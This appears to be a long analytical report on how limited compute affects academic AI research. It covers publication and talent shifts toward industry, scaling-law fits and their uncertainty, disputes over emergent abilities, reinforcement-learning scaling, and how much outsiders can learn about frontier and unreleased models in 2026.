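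Ahmed and Wahed measured compute more directly in a separate regression, using OpenAI's estimates of how much compute the best-known models of each year had used. At AI conferences after 2012, a one-standard-deviation increase in this measure was associated with 29 more company papers per conference per year and 4 more from the top 50 universities. It was associated with fewer papers from universities outside the top 100.

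This evidence is indirect, because the measure has only one value for each year, the same for every organisation, and does not record how much compute any university had. Anything else that rose steeply in AI after 2012, including salaries and investment, could produce much the same pattern.

Ahmed and Wahed also compared the words in abstracts from a leading AI conference. Large companies and top universities emphasized GPUs more, while universities ranked 301–500 put more emphasis on computational cost and on older techniques such as support vector machines. A shortage of compute would produce this difference, but so would having more specialists in the older techniques at the lower-ranked universities.

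Besiroglu and colleagues looked for a similar pattern across about 1.2 million publications in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning from 2012 to 2021. They counted compute-related words in the abstracts and found that a 10% rise in these words was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by academic-only teams. In language modelling, the fall was 2.76%.

This is weaker evidence than the synthetic control study because there is no estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The causation could easily run the other way. Compute-related words increased by 33.0% in industry abstracts over the period and by 17.8% in academic ones, so an influx of companies into a subfield would raise the word count by itself. The word list adds to the problem. Besiroglu and colleagues chose it from abstracts about models trained with at least 10¹⁹ FLOP, and it includes general terms such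 as "size", "memory", "days" and "million". It may partly capture the way that people write about large systems, many of which companies built. (They report that the pattern survives reasonable changes to the list.)

The share of academic-only papers is also an imperfect measure of academic participation. It falls when a professor starts writing papers with a company, even though the professor may have gained access to more compute.

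For the very largest models, training time is more convincing evidence than either study. Eight H100s would need 200 years to train GPT-4, so lack of compute alone is enough to keep out a group with that hardware, whatever the salaries or research interests involved. The statistical studies deal mostly with conference papers, which people can produce with four GPUs, and compute is only one of several plausible causes there. Even with enough chips, universities might not build frontier models, because they would still need the people to do it.

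### Pay and the move to companies

The top-paid AI researchers earn far more in industry than in academia. Akcigit and colleagues found that the threshold for the top 1% of earners in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while in academia it rose from $301,000 to $392,000 (all in 2015 dollars). They also found that average academic pay for AI researchers fell by 22% after inflation, though they suspect this is partly because a growing share are PhD students and adjunct staff.

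As the gap widened, the share of academic AI researchers leaving for industry each year rose from about 2.2% around the start of the 2010s to about 3.4% by the early 2020s. After 2017, the yearly rate at which researchers under 40 moved to large, long-established companies rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for other companies stayed flat.

Akcigit and colleagues connect this change to the transformer, a model design that Google researchers published in 2017. Transformers improved steadily with more data and compute, and large companies had plenty of both. The timing is consistent with compute attracting researchers, but those companies could also afford the best salaries, and the Census data cannot separate the effect of compute from that of salaries.

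Researchers who left also published much less. Akcigit and colleagues compared people who moved from a university to industry with people who moved between universities, since both groups had been willing to change jobs. Three years later, the paper output of those who joined industry had fallen by about 64% relative to the other group's, and their patents had risen by 530%. This largely explains why industry's share of papers barely grows even though it employs far more of the researchers.

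New PhD graduates were also moving to industry. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) followed about 150,000 computer scientists. Between 2005 and 2020, the share of PhD graduates working in academia three years after finishing fell from about 61% to 47%, while the share working at six of the biggest technology companies rose from 5% to 11%.

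Miserocchi and colleagues also used decisions by ICLR, a leading AI conference, to study how companies choose whom to hire. ICLR publishes referees' reports on both accepted and rejected papers, so they could compare accepted and rejected authors with similar backgrounds and paper ratings. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top company by 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs.

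Companies seem to recruit people soon after they show promise in AI, and universities lose researchers who might have led large projects. This loss of talent is an alternative to the compute explanation, but the two are hard to separate. Stanford HAI's policy brief argues that top researchers go where they can get enough compute. If that is right, the compute gap causes some of the movement of talent. Determining how much would require data on how much compute each researcher gained by moving, which neither study has.

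### Engineers and choice of topic

Training a large model also takes specialised engineers to divide the model and its data among many machines, keep the chips busy and deal with hardware failures during training. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that universities rarely employ such engineers, and that machine-learning PhD students mostly work alone or in small teams. Prominent industry papers on language often discuss splitting up training, saving memory and keeping a run stable, topics that hardly appear in the leading academic papers. A university that received a large cluster would still have to compete with companies to hire people to run it.

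Academics may instead prefer other questions. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that small improvements in a well-explored area can be worth a lot to a company but add little new science. The evidence from computer vision doesn't support a large difference in interests, at least before 2020. Kotseruba and colleagues sorted papers into 20 topics and found a similar distribution in industry and academia. This doesn't rule out an academic preference for smaller models, because the topics were broad. Two papers on face recognition would count as the same topic even if one used a thousand times as much compute.

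Researchers' preferences are also not fully separate from compute. If they choose projects to fit the hardware they have, a lack of compute affects research partly by changing which topics they study.

### The Chinese exception

China offers a rough test of whether compute is the reason, because the state has funded work on large models at some institutes there. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Chinese research organisations produced a notable fraction of the large models trained outside industry. They highlight the exceptional funding and compute provided to government-sponsored laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI).

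This counts against the idea that researchers outside companies are uninterested in large models, since some of them build one when they have the resources. It is weaker evidence about compute in particular, because BAAI's funding could pay for engineers and researchers as well as chips. The exception also looks less significant now, because BAAI is not among the 20 organisations that Stanford HAI lists for notable models in 2025. Eight of the 20 are Chinese companies, led by Alibaba with 11 models.

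## What can small experiments show about large models?

University groups rarely train the largest models, but they can train small ones and extrapolate. AI companies do the same before a big run because they can usually afford only one attempt. Small runs are a fair guide to a larger model's average error and to some design choices, but a poor guide to which tasks the larger model will be able to do.

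### The formula for loss

The most widely used scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* is the loss at the end of training, and *N* and *D* are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. *E* is a floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable, and increasing *N* or *D* does not reduce it. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text. *A* and *B* set the size of these penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. With α at about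 0.34, doubling the parameters cuts the second term by 21%.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the token that comes next, so a loss of 2.53 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2.53, or about 8%.

### Two fits to the same runs

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they read 240 of the runs off a published chart, using the colour of each dot to recover its loss. Their best fit had different coefficients. These are the two formulas, first the one by Hoffmann and colleagues and then the re-analysis:

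$$L = 1.6934 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.3392}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.2849}}$$

$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

Take a model with 10⁹ parameters and 2 × 10¹⁰ training tokens. By the 6*ND* rule it needs 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is about three weeks on one A100 at the rate the EngGPT2 developers achieved. Then take a model with a thousand times as many parameters and a thousand times as much text. It needs a million times the compute, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, six times the estimate for GPT-4. The two formulas give these losses (with each figure rounded separately):

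| Model | Fit | Floor | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ parameters, 2 × 10¹⁰ tokens | Hoffmann | 1.693 | 0.360 | 0.477 | 2.53 |
| | Re-analysis | 1.817 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 |
| 10¹² parameters, 2 × 10¹³ tokens | Hoffmann | 1.693 | 0.035 | 0.067 | 1.79 |
| | Re-analysis | 1.817 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 1.88 |

For the small model, the formulas give the same loss to two decimal places. The first has a lower floor and a larger data penalty, which are hard to tell apart using small runs. At the larger size, both penalties are close to zero, so most of the loss is the floor, which differs between the formulas.

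A gap of 0.08 in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. Under the first formula, a developer who kept the same ratio of text to parameters could reach a loss of 1.88 with about a fiftieth of the compute. Under the second, a loss of 1.79 is below the floor, so nobody could ever reach it with this kind of model and data.

Besiroglu and colleagues fitted the reconstructed data significantly better than Hoffmann and colleagues did, and their curve predicts higher loss at large scale. Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The body of their paper also rounds β to 0.28, and using the rounded coefficients raises the predicted loss of the small model from 2.53 to 2.58.

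Correcting such mistakes does not remove the problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for other curves that fit four sets of published runs, including the reconstructed one, at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set, the most and least optimistic estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of that gap arose because the standard procedure had not reached the best fit. But on artificial data, estimates from two curves with fitting errors within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

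Companies face the same uncertainty whenever they scale up by a factor of 300, but they then train the model and find out which curve was right.

### Choosing a design

Small runs are more useful for deciding how to build a model than for forecasting its loss. Hoffmann and colleagues mainly wanted to know how to divide a compute budget between parameters and text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that someone with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2.

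*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* tested the advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and trained on over four times as much text. It did better than Gopher across a wide range of tasks. In one of the three methods behind the advice, the largest runs used 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/190 of Gopher's budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, a 2025 re-examination, found that the advice still held after deliberate changes to the data and method.

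The earlier advice was wrong partly because it relied on small experiments. Many of the runs by Kaplan and colleagues had fewer than 100 million parameters, and all used the same schedule for the learning rate, which is how far each training step moves the parameters. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) points to other choices that distort small runs, such as warming up the learning rate for too long and leaving the model's final layer out of the compute count. The Kaplan paper, published in 2020, came largely from OpenAI, and companies with large clusters still followed its bad extrapolation and built models that were too big for the text they trained on.

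Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. The smallest model trains in under an hour on one GPU. They found that the main obstacle was tuning the hyperparameters, the settings a researcher picks before training, such as the learning rate. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 it appeared, and with 256 it was accurate. Good settings were easier to find for larger models: about 8% of random settings came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million.

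This suggests that some academics who found small models uninformative had not tuned them enough. Thorough tuning is also practical at this size, since one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million.

Lourie and colleagues used small runs to test whether transformers work better with the layers that keep a network's internal values in a stable range placed before each main step (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). The field had taken nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. The small runs also favoured pre-norm, and together used about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs. But when the fit gave each design its own floor, the extrapolated curves crossed and post-norm eventually came out ahead. The researchers trusted the results near their data more, but they also knew the accepted answer in advance, which makes it easier to decide which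 part of a curve to believe.

Small experiments can compare changes to a model more easily than changes to its training data, because a model's loss depends on the text it is tested on. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used more than 20,000 runs to check whether small models rank data sets in the same order as large ones. The correlation between the rankings was below 0.75 at ordinary learning rates but rose above 0.92 at very low ones. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that small models usually respond to a change of training data much as large ones do, even when the small models do no better than random guessing on the task. The match became poor when the small model was about 370 times smaller than the large one.

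### From loss to tasks

A forecast of a model's loss isn't enough to predict what the model will be able to do. Loss is an average over every token in a body of text, and any particular skill is irrelevant to most of them. A model could become much better at long division with almost no change in its average loss, because so little of the text contains long division.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-analysed existing data on how task performance changes as loss falls. Performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely.

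Loss can still be enough to choose between two designs. Other researchers have found that models trained on the same data to the same loss tend to have the same abilities, and Lourie, Cho and colleagues confirmed this on several easy tasks. An academic may therefore be able to tell which of two designs is better without knowing what either would do at a thousand times the size. Someone forecasting when AI will automate a job needs to know what the larger model would do.

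### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) made the strongest claim that small models do not show what larger models will be able to do. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Their evidence was charts of task performance against training compute for model families such as GPT-3 and LaMDA. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across several sciences, describes eight such charts, including one for arithmetic. On these tasks, performance stays near random guessing as compute grows, then rises well above it.

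If that is right, someone who sees only the flat part of the chart could reasonably conclude that scale does not improve performance on the task, and would be badly wrong.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose that a task has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the score counts only fully correct answers, it is *p*¹⁰:

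| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The ability to produce digits improves steadily, while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test can hide the early progress, because a model with a 0.6% chance of answering each question correctly will, more often than not, get nothing right in a test of 100 questions.

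Schaeffer and colleagues found that the jumps in arithmetic disappeared when they gave credit for partly correct answers or used larger tests. Across BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found no emergent abilities under most scoring methods. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable scoring method.

Other researchers have challenged parts of this. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that jumps remain in tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols, and that the criterion for calling a BIG-Bench result emergent is debatable. (It requires the difference between the best and worst scores to be 100 times the median difference.)

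A more technical objection is that a smooth score can improve through better calibration, without the model learning anything about the questions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examines the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth (lower is better). On four-option questions whose correct answers are evenly spread, a model that always answers "A" with complete certainty averages 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Neither uses any information from the questions. The paper also reports that on some tasks, performance stays at chance until the loss falls below a threshold and only then improves, even when measured with continuous scores.

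Chance also affects what a model learns. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models on addition, changing only the random numbers that set their starting state and the order of the data. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that could handle longer sums than it had trained on and one that mostly could not. Picking one model of each size could therefore make performance appear either to rise smoothly with size or to jump suddenly. A company that trains a single frontier model also sees only one of the possible results, although nobody knows whether the largest models vary this much.

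By 2026 the evidence suggested that the way models are scored explains some reported jumps but not all of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, reaches this conclusion because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal representations during single training runs. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in the mechanism.

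Schaeffer and colleagues offered small groups a useful remedy, measuring partial progress instead of complete success. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) offer another in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale, and used that shift to predict the scale at which it would appear without the extra training. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models with up to four times the compute would have the ability. The compute used for notable models doubles every five months, so a fourfold range gives only ten months' warning.

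Neither remedy fully makes up for what a small group lacks. A user who wants a sum done correctly needs the whole answer to be right, so forecasting when models will be reliable enough means extrapolating *p* into a region where small errors matter a great deal.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

Small experiments can also understate how much a method helps. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared published models and estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the source of that gain by removing improvements one at a time from a small transformer. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10. Adding improvements from other papers brought the total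 to less than 100.

They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the kind of network that was standard for language before 2017, at several sizes. At a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a lower loss, which takes a larger model, it needed 29 times as much. The gap grows because the two curves have different slopes. Suppose that loss above the floor falls as *k*₁*C*^−*a* for the old method and *k*₂*C*^−*b* for the new one, where *C* is compute. The old method then needs *f* times as much compute as the new one to reach the same loss, with

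$$f(C) = \left(\frac{k_1}{k_2}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,1-a/b}$$

If the exponents are equal, *C* cancels and the gain is the same at every scale. If *b* is larger than *a*, the gain rises with compute.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to a typical large budget of 2023 and estimated that the switch to transformers produced a 352-fold gain. The better division between parameters and text produced a further 3.7-fold gain, and all the changes together produced a gain of about 3,360-fold. They concluded that large developers have gained far more from new algorithms than small ones, and that an important method may look modest until someone tries it with a large budget. They also raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better.

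This is probably the best evidence that a lack of compute hides something important, but it extrapolates from tiny models, transformers with at most 29 million parameters and LSTMs with at most 20.5 million, to budgets of about 10²² FLOP. The researchers tuned the LSTMs as well as they could but found little earlier work on scaling them, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The 2024 study of published models had tested for changes in the exponents and found them negligible, but it covered only existing models, in which newer methods and larger budgets tend to go together.

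*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but explains it differently. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large compute budgets because budgets were growing. Had compute stayed fixed, they might have found better methods for small models. If so, small-scale research is at less of an inherent disadvantage than the history suggests.

The result is also encouraging for universities, because Gundlach's team at MIT detected the difference in slope with small models on academic supercomputers. A researcher who compared the two designs at a single small size would have seen a factor of about eight and might have stopped there. Testing several sizes showed that the factor grew with model size. It helped that the team already knew transformers had won.

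### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Much of the recent progress in language models has come after pretraining, from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran what they call the first large systematic study of how this scales. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of test problems that the model solved:

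$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

*R_C* is the pass rate after spending compute *C* on reinforcement learning, and *R*₀ is the pass rate at the start. Here *A* is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the rise is. (*A* and *B* have nothing to do with the letters in the loss formula.)

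Training methods had different performance ceilings, and the method that was ahead early often ended up behind. Training on fewer problems at a time gave better results at first but levelled off sooner. Raising the limit on answer length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A group that stopped early would have picked the worse option in both cases. In one set-up, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, so rounding errors caused part of what had appeared to be a limit of reinforcement learning.

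The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200s, which are newer than the H100. The typical academic in the 2024 survey, with four GPUs, would need over 11 years to supply that many hours, on slower chips:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Time on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the curve can be fitted reliably | 1,500 | 16 days |
| First comparison of a design choice | 3,500–4,000 | 5–6 weeks |
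| Longer comparison | 16,000 | 5½ months |
| Largest single run | 100,000 | 2.9 years |
| Whole study | over 400,000 | over 11 years |

Khatri and colleagues write that dependence on large experiments "sidelines most of the academic community", and they offer their curves as a way to reduce that dependence. So far the curves have predicted only a short way ahead. In most tests, the researchers fitted a curve to the first half of a run and predicted the second half, a twofold extrapolation. Several of the researchers had university affiliations and did the work at Meta, so some academics do get experience with large experiments through a company.

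Studies that used less compute have had mixed success. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also extrapolated by a factor of nearly two. A straight line against the logarithm of compute fitted the early data well but then predicted too much improvement, while an S-shaped curve levelled off as the real results did. Predictions held up for mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which does not focus on language models, successfully extrapolated by a factor of a hundred after replacing the usual reward with a smoother rating of skill. Universities can contribute to this work. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), on how to allocate compute in reinforcement learning for language models, relied partly on a cluster at Carnegie Mellon University.

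Reasoning models also use more computation when they answer, by writing out long chains of intermediate steps. There is less evidence on how much this helps. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg of Epoch AI that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute but made answers much more expensive.

Experiments that only have a model answer questions take far less compute than experiments that train one. To measure progress, Khatri and colleagues had an eight-billion-parameter model attempt 1,000 problems 16 times each, with up to 14,336 tokens per attempt, or at most 230 million tokens in total. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 15 hours on one A100 at the EngGPT2 rate. Real systems generate text less efficiently, but a university group can run the experiment even if it takes several times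 as long. The same test would take about 80 days with a model that uses a trillion parameters for every token.

### Which way the errors run

Researchers can become too sceptical if they read a score of zero as a lack of progress or judge a method at one small size. Small experiments can also make a method look too good. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tested 11 optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Earlier papers had reported large speed-ups over AdamW, the standard choice. Most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers tuned AdamW equally well, and the remaining speed-up shrank as models grew, to a factor of 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) likewise found that some optimizers lost their lead in larger models or longer runs.

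Multiplying the gains from small individual improvements also exaggerates progress. Gundlach and colleagues got a factor of 21.7 this way, but the changes together improved results by a factor of only 7.9.

A researcher can be optimistic about an optimizer without being optimistic about AI in general, and one who has watched a dozen promising tricks fail at larger sizes might well become more doubtful of the field's claims. The optimistic errors more relevant to forecasts of overall progress are estimating too low a floor for the loss, as in the original Hoffmann fit, and extrapolating in a straight line from a curve that is about to flatten.

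Small experiments are most likely to make researchers too sceptical when they judge models by complete success on hard tasks, where models score zero until they are large. Researchers can correct much of this bias by using better scoring or by testing larger models that others have trained.

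## What can academics learn about frontier models from outside?

Academics who cannot train a frontier model can still learn about one. They can use it, inspect its weights (the values of its parameters), read about how its developer trained it, or hear about results the developer has not published. A researcher can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others, and in late 2026 outsiders have very different amounts of each:

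| Kind of knowledge | What it is good for | What outsiders have |
|---|---|---|
| Using a model | Measuring what it can do | Most frontier models, once they are on general release |
| Inspecting its weights | Studying how it works, or retraining it | Models some months behind the best closed ones |
| Knowing its data and training | Explaining why it does well or badly | Very little for frontier models, nearly everything for some smaller ones |
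| Knowing unpublished results | Anticipating the next models | Whatever companies choose to announce |

### Using a released model

A professor can use a newly released model on the same day as any other customer, often at modest cost. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results on long-standing open problems, produced by an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, the company's next major model. The Decoder puts the cost of generating all ten at about $2,000, at the prices of the model OpenAI was then selling. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read weblog, took the company to mean less than $2,000 for each, but a research grant could cover either total.

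Academics have done impressive work with products anyone can buy. Meta says mathematicians used the ordinary chat window of its Muse Spark model to help solve five open problems (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems*, 2026).

Outside testing is limited by what companies disclose, a problem that has little to do with money. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a high score comes from memorized answers. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests. At least six companies had no published policy on versions, which makes it hard to know whether two experiments a month apart used the same model.

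The model a company announces may also differ from the one it sells. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, found that the released version of OpenAI's o3 did worse than the preview they had tested earlier. The article also says that the public learned of OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a supposedly independent mathematics benchmark, only after the company had set a record on it.

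Some models go to chosen users first. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes a limited preview before the model became generally available on July 9, 2026. Astra also reached selected organisations before everyone else.

### What companies disclose about training

The transparency index awards up to 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model, including data, compute and training methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the size or make-up of their training data and gave outsiders no way to examine or replicate it. Only IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, disclosed how much compute their final training run used. Wan and colleagues note that the developers thought to use the most compute are the most secretive about it.

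The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. This overstates the decline in transparency, because Wan and colleagues also made the test harder: 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. But some companies did stop disclosing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ FLOP) but not in 2025. The 2025 index covers the flagship models of May 2025, so it may miss later disclosures.

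IBM's disclosures suggest what other developers withhold. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. The estimate also included $4 million for processing data, $2 million for searching for good settings, and the rest for post-training and its experiments. If frontier developers divide their budgets similarly, most of what they learn from this spending comes from work that isn't visible in the finished model. An outsider with full access to the model would still not know which ideas failed.

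Suppose a new model is much better at programming than the last one. An academic can measure the improvement within days, but the measurement won't show whether it came from ten times the compute, a large set of examples that programmers wrote for training, or a better method of reinforcement learning. The cause matters for forecasts because companies can keep increasing compute for as long as they can pay for it, whereas a new data set may help only once.

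Secrecy about training data can even leave academics unsure whether a model learned from their own work. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, spent almost a year on problems related to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex extensively and made a breakthrough on August 15, 2026. Three weeks later, an OpenAI model solved the famous open problem about these equations. In a statement quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on his Codex sessions, which contained all the pair's drafts. The company told him the model did not look up user data, but he says he got no answer when he asked again about training.

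### A model outsiders could not test

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the model that produced them only as an "internal frontier model", and nobody outside the company could use it. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published only the results it considered significant. If each group came from one problem, about 9% of the problems led to a published result, but this selection makes it hard to treat that figure as a success rate.

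Outsiders can check the proofs, many of which OpenAI translated into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others.

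A correct proof shows that the model succeeded on that problem. Someone has to run the model to find out how often it produces a convincing but wrong proof, or whether it is equally good at chemistry. A panel of mathematicians that advises OpenAI had urged companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the compute behind such results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI provided estimates of the compute and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten groups of results. It did not disclose the prompts or the model's name, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports.

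A lack of computing power does not explain why academics cannot repeat this work. The average result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a subscription product. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* adds that nearly all the results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt. A mathematician could probably afford to rerun one of them if OpenAI sold access to the model. But the Navier–Stokes proof, from the same model, took about 10,000 agents 88 hours and cost millions of dollars, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026).

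OpenAI has disclosed even less about one later result. On October 26 it announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of modern physics, rests on sound mathematics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The article also describes a study led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, which found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof did not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem. Outsiders could find the mismatch only because OpenAI had published both versions, and they can't check the Yang–Mills proof in the same way until the company releases it.

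### How long outsiders wait

Outsiders often hear about a result long before they can use the model behind it. OpenAI's agents finished the Navier–Stokes proof on September 5 and the company announced it on September 8, so the news took three days. Access takes longer. These are three cases with usable dates, all from OpenAI:

| Model | First known result or use | Access for outsiders | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
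| o3 | December 20, 2024 | April 16, 2025 | 117 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 1, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 33 days |
| Model behind the October manuscripts | September 1, 2026 | None by October 31, 2026 | At least 60 days |

The o3 dates come from Epoch AI's database. For the last row, OpenAI says it began the Navier–Stokes effort after hearing rumours on September 1, partly because of a "step change in performance" of its internal model. Resident's *The Day Artificial Intelligence Challenged the Greatest Minds in Mathematics* (2026) still described the model as unreleased on October 31.

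Each delay is a minimum, because staff must have been using the model before the first date in the table. The sample could also make typical delays look shorter or longer than they are, because it contains only models that OpenAI chose to talk about early. A company may do that when release is close, or when it expects a long wait and wants the credit now. Hoskins's claim that companies test stronger systems months before releasing them looks about right, although the known wait for Astra was only a few weeks.

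Unreleased models are common in the field. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, and described the attempt in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist thought the model had probably solved at least five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*. In May, another unreleased model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Epoch AI's database also lists a mathematics system from Google DeepMind as unreleased.

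Insiders do not necessarily see far ahead either. When OpenAI announced Astra's ten results in August, the company's researcher Noam Brown wrote, "Sadly, no Millennium Prize Problems (yet)", referring to seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Five weeks later, OpenAI had a proof for one of them, Navier–Stokes. Brown's "yet" suggests he was hopeful, but the company did not begin its attempt on the whole set until September.

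### Open-weight models

Researchers who download a model's weights can run experiments that are impossible through a chat window. They can retrain the model, record its internal values as it runs, or remove part of it to see what stops working. They can also keep the same version for as long as they like.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January, based on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For example, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, in November 2025. Epoch AI had previously estimated an average lag of three months.

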